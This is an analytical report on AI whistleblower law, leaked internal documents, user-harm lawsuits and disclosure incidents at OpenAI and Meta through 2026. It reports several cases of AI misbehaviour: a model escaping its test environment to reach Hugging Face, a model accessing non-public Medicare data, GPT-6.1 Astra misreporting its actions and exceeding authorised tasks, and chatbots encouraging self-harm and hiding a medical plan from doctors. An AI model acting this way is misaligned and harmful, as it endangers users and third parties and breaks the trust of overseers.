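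The hardest demand to accept is the one about publishing confidential information, because AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. Their staff know how to get past a model's safeguards and where its security is weak. A researcher who published a test of a model's knowledge of biology to show that the company had run it badly might also reveal dangerous knowledge. If anyone in a meeting could later publish what was said, managers would also write less down or invite fewer safety researchers, and the candid messages that have been the best evidence about OpenAI would become rarer.

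The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed. Until a company had such a process, its staff would remain free to go to the public. This gives the company a reason to build one, because it would regain some secrecy.

The weak point is that the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was "adequate" or had "failed". An employee whose concern the board rejected would probably say the process had failed, while the directors would say they had considered the concern and disagreed. The independent organization in the signatories' second demand might have settled such disputes, but no body had that job in 2024.

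### What the companies changed

The companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement. OpenAI backed away from its non-disparagement clauses in May 2024. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing dangerous models, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. The same month, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy, which describes the hotline and forbids retaliation against people who use it in good faith.

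These channels belong to the companies, so someone who uses an internal hotline has to trust the employer not to work out who called. That is weaker than the verifiable anonymity the signatories wanted. Neither company appears to have given staff a route to an independent expert organization, or promised not to punish someone who publishes confidential information after the internal route fails. No large AI company seems to have adopted all four principles.

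A culture of open criticism is much harder to check. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic has no finished plan for controlling superintelligence and kept his job, which is a good sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a worrying example from OpenAI. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who are campaigning for stronger laws, argue that this uncertainty itself discourages other employees from speaking up, and it probably does, even if OpenAI's account is true.

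### Whistleblower law by the end of 2026

The law has changed more than company policy has, though unevenly.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
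| New York's labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors in any industry | A breach of law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | In force in this form since 2022 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers and contractors | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer, regulators and, in some cases, the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
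| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a "substantial and specific danger" | Managers, the Justice Department and Congress | Not passed |

California wrote its rules for the companies the signatories had worked for. It requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, which makes part of the letter's second demand a legal duty. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, because managing risk isn't her job. The law also sets a high bar for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion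 in damage.

An incident in July 2026 shows why these definitions matter. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the danger beforehand, believed it was substantial and specific, and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing US law would protect her.

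In California she would need to be in a safety role and have good reason to think the danger came from a catastrophic risk. A break-in at one company probably falls short of that, although she might argue that a model able to do this could soon do far worse. New York has no threshold of deaths or dollars, so she would have a better case there, but most of OpenAI's staff work in California. Under the EU directive she would need a job with a connection to Europe and evidence linking the danger to a breach of the AI Act, perhaps of the duty to secure the most powerful models. The proposed federal law fits her case best, because it would protect a warning about a serious danger whether or not anyone had broken a law.

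The signatories' description of whistleblower law was therefore accurate for most American employees but too broad. In 2024, New York already protected employees who warned about dangers that broke no law. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, also did, under a 1998 act covering reports that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

Of the four laws, only the EU directive comes close to meeting the demand about going public. It lets a worker speak publicly if regulators have failed to act in time, or if she has good grounds to fear retaliation or imminent danger to the public. The American laws protect reports to officials and managers, as the federal bill would, but none of these would protect an employee who took confidential safety documents to a newspaper.

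The companies' duty to share information has also grown since the signatories called it weak. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports received from employees. A low number of reports could mean that staff had few worries or that few of them qualified for protection.

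### The bill in Congress

Grassley, whose staff had pressed OpenAI for records in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also bar companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, which keeps them out of public view. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee handling it. That committee had not acted by June 2026.

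That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The defence bill then stalled in the Senate for unrelated reasons. A vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to military action involving Iran and to the overall level of funding (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

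Unless the protections become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Coons will be in the majority, and Grassley will lose his committee chair. The roundup also describes a plan by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help build their successors. Such rules would make the public less dependent on individual employees taking risks to disclose problems.

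### The former employees' brief of April 2025

Ten months after the letter, 12 former OpenAI employees tried to give a court evidence about a particular promise. Four of them, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, had signed the 2024 letter, and this time all 12 gave their names. Through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, they asked to file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit. Such a brief comes from someone outside the dispute who hopes to help the judge. Goldman reported that most of the 12 had worked on AI safety or policy.

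Former OpenAI staff objected to the company's plan at the time to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Removing that control would "fundamentally violate its mission", they wrote in a brief quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). Unlike the 2024 letter, the brief described meetings, memos and assurances from inside the company.

They mostly described agreement between OpenAI's private and public positions. Leaders had told both staff and the public that the nonprofit's control mattered, then later planned to end it. Doing so would have broken a promise, which is different from hiding a belief. In a separate declaration, Markov went further and called OpenAI's charter a smoke screen, but he was inferring the leaders' motives.

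Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the request the following month. Judges generally want legal argument from outsiders and prefer to hear facts from witnesses, whom the other side can question. Campbell, one of the 12, testified in 2026, so OpenAI's lawyers could test her account but not the others'.

Less than two weeks after the former employees went to court, some of them joined Hinton, Russell and other academics in signing another open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which they also sent to OpenAI's nonprofit board, Fortune reported. In early May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letters were probably a minor influence, because the attorneys general had the power to sue over the plan, which former staff lacked. Still, OpenAI conceded the signatories'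 central point, at least formally. They might reasonably answer that control means less when nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2024, 13 people signed the "Right to Warn" letter, six of them anonymously. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total passed 1,200 within a day.

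The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing better ones. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the means to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

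The signatories included Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Nanda, Leike and Schulman. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was the one conspicuous absence.

Staff were clearly more willing to identify themselves in 2026 than in 2024. However, the 2024 signatories were asking their employers to give up a power over them, while the 2026 signatories were asking the government to act, with their employers' approval. Even so, nearly a quarter of the 2026 signatories withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, has 867 named entries and 267 anonymous ones. Some people may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted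 to avoid online abuse or keep their names out of politics.

The signatories also disagreed about how bad things were. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A third OpenAI employee, who posts under a pseudonym, signed but said that he was not in favour of stopping and that he looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". All three could accept the same text because it commits them to little.

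Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, criticised the statement for this reason. He thought most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break into other companies' systems, while many signatories had in mind machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was the right choice because it got more people to sign. If they are right, the gap between private and public views came partly from the wording, because some signatories were privately much more worried than the statement suggested and readers couldn't tell which ones.

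### What share of staff agree

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked a defined sample of staff at the leading AI companies how dangerous they think their work is and reported the response rate. The closest substitute is a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those invited. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Many respondents worked at universities, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

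Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the first evening. He divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
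| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares come from signatures, not a survey of every employee, and a person who did not sign may have disagreed, missed the message or disliked open letters. The totals also include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. If only a third of Anthropic's employees work on its models and all its signatories came from that third, 29% of that third would have signed. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed.

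The ranking of the companies is more informative than the percentages. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times that of Google DeepMind's. This fits Coxon's impression that concern about AI's stakes runs deeper at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, which made signing easy for their employees.

### Whether the endorsements narrowed the gap

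OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" almost immediately, which brought their public position on danger closer to what insiders had reported. Senior executives at rival companies went beyond the 2023 statement on extinction. They said publicly that their own work might soon outrun their ability to control it, and that competition kept any of them from slowing down alone. This is close to Brundage's 2024 claim that OpenAI's leaders did not really dispute how unready the company was.

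The endorsement is weaker evidence about staff opinion because OpenAI helped shape the wording, as Altman told reporters, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff can sincerely sign a text that suits management even if it leaves out whatever they and their managers disagree about. The endorsement also required little sacrifice from the companies, since the request went to Washington and any slowdown would bind their competitors as well.

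OpenAI's endorsement was also less urgent than the text, though the two don't contradict each other. The signatories, including the company's chief scientist, wrote that AI companies believe they "could be close" to automating research. OpenAI wrote only that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Six weeks later Coxon, who had recent experience of both companies, accused executives of toning down their fears for the press.

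Neither company's endorsement mentioned the right the 13 signatories had asked for in 2024. An employee in San Francisco who believes a particular model is unsafe, and whose managers disagree, can now sign a general statement of concern alongside the chief executive. But the company can still fire and sue her if she gives a journalist the test results that worry her.

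## Leaks, records requests and user-harm lawsuits across the industry

Most of the private papers discussed so far became public because of the fight over who should run OpenAI. Reporters, bereaved families and governments have since obtained other records from OpenAI and Meta. They had no stake in that fight, so these records help show whether the gaps between private and public views extend beyond it.

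### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In May 2023 Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and he later toured world capitals calling for global regulation. On 20 June Perrigo reported that OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter rules (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). He obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests.

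In September 2022, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that its general-purpose systems should not be classed as "high risk" by default. The draft placed strict duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", though customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and said that requiring labels on such material would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

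The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI's seven-page document mattered. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

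This contradiction is weaker than it first seems. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony, and it was about GPT-3, whereas he wanted licences for the most powerful systems. Someone can consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and strict rules for the most powerful systems. Altman was also openly criticising the AI Act by May 2023. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, and later withdrew the warning.

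Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, made the better criticism. He complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but objected when they wanted to make those measures a legal minimum. In the white paper, OpenAI called its approach "industry-leading" and seemed to suggest that its precautions should keep its systems out of the strict category. People who heard Altman ask for regulation that spring would not have guessed that his company had spent part of the previous year trying to narrow the most comprehensive AI law then in preparation. The gap between OpenAI's public and private positions is moderate, but the evidence for it is very good. The Commission kept the papers as ordinary records, and Time published the white paper in full, so readers don't have to rely on selected excerpts.

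### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that set out what the company's AI assistant and its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram were allowed to produce. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the 200-page document had a section on users who describe themselves as children, where Meta's staff wrote that it was acceptable to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Elsewhere they allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

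Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report reprinted by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said that, after Reuters began asking questions, it had removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children.

This document is the strongest internal evidence from any company other than OpenAI, because it was approved policy. Meta's legal and ethics departments had agreed on the text, whereas an alarmed email would show only what one employee thought. Within weeks, Meta deleted a rule that its own lawyers had approved, which suggests that nobody wanted to defend it in public.

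The document is limited as evidence because it describes acceptable outputs as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and it doesn't show how often a chatbot actually spoke to a child in this way. The first limit does little to excuse Meta, however, since such a document is meant to define what is unacceptable.

Meta also could not say that the danger was new to it. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company in 2023 about the risks of chatbots to minors. In a second letter, written after the Reuters report, he complained that Meta had disregarded the first and had "unfortunately proven my warnings right". Markey campaigns on children's safety online, so his criticism of Meta is unsurprising, but the date of his first letter is on record.

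Meta's rules became public without anyone suing a co-founder or dismissing a chief executive. Together with Anthropic's secret non-disparagement terms, they are good evidence that OpenAI is not the only AI company to have dropped internal arrangements after outsiders objected to them or to similar ones elsewhere. Meta's rules concerned harm to present users, which critics of the 2023 extinction statement said the statement would obscure.

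### What the Raine family's lawyers allege

OpenAI publishes its equivalent of Meta's rules, and bereaved families have used those rules in lawsuits against the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that the company rushed the testing of GPT-4o and loosened its rules on self-harm to keep people talking.

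A complaint is one side's opening document, and no judge or jury has tested its claims. Lawyers may also plead facts "on information and belief", meaning their clients believe them without first-hand knowledge. The Raines' lawyers use that phrase for one of their most serious claims, that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about self-harm and psychosis after May 2024.

The Raine lawyers add little about testing to what newspapers had already reported. They write that OpenAI squeezed months of planned evaluation into a week "according to reports", and quote the employee who said that the company had failed at the process. They also write that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, but they cite no document or witness for this. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for another plaintiff, contains the same claims and adds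 that Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence about Altman. The two complaints repeat the same press reports, so they do not corroborate each other. The Raine complaint is also wrong that every director who fired Altman was forced out, since D'Angelo kept his seat.

The claims about the rules are much easier to check. Under OpenAI's guidelines of July 2022, the chatbot had to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the new rules, when a user raised mental health, the model "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

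These changes happened, but the lawyers are guessing at the reason. They say OpenAI wanted more engagement, which may well be true of a company trying to keep hundreds of millions of users. But a flat refusal can also be a bad answer to someone in despair, and the 2024 rules told the model to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources. According to TIME, the rules also said that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told the magazine that this contradicted the order to keep talking. The lawyers also overstate the older rule. They write that it banned any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce concerns content that promotes or depicts it. OpenAI had published each version, so the change was public, but internal messages could still reveal a gap between the company's private and public reasons for it.

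The strongest part of the complaint concerns long conversations. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it published figures comparing the new model with GPT-4o. In tests of how the models handled requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

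The lawyers argue that OpenAI admitted the flaw only because of their lawsuit. The dates don't support that very well, because the company published the 73.5% figure 19 days before the family sued. But "learned over time" implies that OpenAI had known for a while before it told users, and Adam's parents could not have read any such warning in April. The important question is how long it had known, and a dated internal test result would probably answer that.

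The lawyers also say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that nothing interrupted the conversations. If the count is right, it may help prove negligence. It does not show that anyone at the company privately thought he was in danger, because the complaint does not identify anyone who read the messages.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court answer of November 2025, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, PolitiFact reported. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats.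 The company filed the transcripts under seal, so only the court and the parties could read them. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Seven more plaintiffs filed similar suits against OpenAI in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another three on 16 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The same month, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who had died, alleged that GPT-4o had drawn up a plan for her to stop taking her medication and had urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that her parents' lawyers also rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets a firm limit on copyright but not on medical advice. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model.

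OpenAI is not the only defendant. In 2024 a parent sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the death of a 14-year-old. The company denied the allegations. The number of suits is poor evidence about which company is most careless, because ChatGPT has far more users than most of its rivals. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million a week. So far, none of these cases appears to have made public an internal message like the ones in *Musk v. Altman*. If internal documents do come out, the most useful will be those that explain the rule changes and show when the discovery about long conversations was made.

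### The sealed records from Tumbler Ridge

Another set of lawsuits concerns what OpenAI knew about a user. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI confirmed that month that in June 2025 it had banned an account connected with the shooter, and that a second account had remained active. It had not told the police about the first account because it judged that the material did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. In April Altman published a letter regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities.

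OpenAI's private assessment of the danger, made eight months before the public heard of it, turned out to be terribly wrong. It is harder to say whether it was unreasonable at the time. Many people type violent fantasies into a chatbot and never hurt anyone, so reporting all of them would send the police to many harmless users. Outsiders cannot judge the assessment without seeing the conversations, which OpenAI spent months trying to keep confidential.

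OpenAI lost on 3 December 2026, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the sealed material in the California lawsuits made public. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had relied on the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy rules in British Columbia. The judge rejected all three arguments. She noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy and that the government of British Columbia, a plaintiff, opposed it. She let the parties black out little more than instructions for making weapons, and set 8 December for filing the rest.

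OpenAI's stated reasons may have been sincere, because these conversations are private by nature and a police inquiry was under way. In April it told Global News (*OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*) that it had a zero-tolerance policy on helping people commit violence, and that it had improved how it assesses threats and detects people who return after a ban. But in both this case and the Raines', the plaintiffs wanted more of the record made public than OpenAI did. Even after unsealing, the complaints are one side's account, since lawyers pick which exchanges to quote, but the quotations are far better evidence than the lawyers' description of them.

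### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed problems with one of its own models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back with them.

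The Wall Street Journal broke the story, but the findings were described on the record by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, rather than by an anonymous employee. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also told reporters that what the company calls "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, had decreased, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

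Outsiders learned about the rushed tests of GPT-4o two months after its 2024 launch, from mostly anonymous staff. This time the head of the responsible team described the failure before any customer had the model. The company also gave up a product it had meant to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and statements are generally more believable when they cost the speaker money.

OpenAI had reasons to want the story told. Earlier that month, Altman had backed a call to slow the industry down, and the cancelled launch made his support look more serious. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where OpenAI would have had to explain the missing model anyway.

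The larger weakness is that outsiders got the conclusion without the measurements behind it. Jain said the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not name. The phrase "more deceptive than its predecessor" doesn't show how often either model deceived people. The private assessment and the public statement appear to match, but OpenAI supplied both, and nobody else has compared them.

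### The Medicare portal

During an evaluation on 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, during a review of its training incidents that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident about two weeks later and said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay.

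The Australian government's emails and text messages about the delay, almost 100 pages, went to parliament and became public on 23 November. They told Australians more than OpenAI had chosen to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline, in which OpenAI had an internal record of the access by 12 August and waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. The documents also revealed delays in Canberra, so OpenAI was not responsible for all of the time it took to inform the public.

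OpenAI's public position in those weeks was general. In his April statement of principles, Altman had written that the company deserved enormous scrutiny and would have to work with governments to solve safety problems. It is hard to see how governments could help solve a problem they didn't know about, though silence about a particular incident doesn't strictly contradict his statement.

Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent Kwon, who had also apologised to staff over the exit agreements. "Our response here was not good enough," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to the affected organisations, but had learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". He called the access accidental,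 and the company said the model had not reached any personal health records.

His explanation is plausible, because a first report based on half the facts can mislead people. A company worried about legal liability would also say this, and the Australian government was considering whether the access had broken the law. Public information doesn't show whether concern about accuracy or about liability mattered more.

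Kwon also made an admission relevant to the Superalignment team's missing computing power. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". That is still below the 20% that Altman had promised senators, though his figure covered all safety work.

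### How long outsiders waited

The cases from 2026 reached outsiders faster than the earlier ones did, where the dates are known.

| Matter | When the company knew | When outsiders learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's requests on the AI Act | September 2022 | June 2023 | A reporter's records requests |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Before August 2025 | August 2025 | Reuters saw the document |
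| The banned Tumbler Ridge account | June 2025 | February 2026 | The shooting |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | Not public | September 2026 | A newspaper report, with OpenAI's comments |
| Access to Medicare data | By 12 August 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI's email, then the prime minister |

Disclosure has probably improved, but five cases are too few to establish a trend, and the improvement began under pressure, when OpenAI started looking for incidents after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the access if OpenAI had not written to it. The public therefore cannot rely on victims to report such incidents, and depends on the company being willing to search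 its own records and admit what it finds.

This makes it hard to compare companies. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company was not aware of any incident involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring if Anthropic searched as hard as OpenAI did, but a company may also report fewer incidents because it searched less thoroughly.

The Australian government is considering a rule that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome one. The rule's effect would depend largely on its deadline. European law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Under a similar limit, counted from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August, the company would have had to report by 15 August, almost four weeks before it sent its email.
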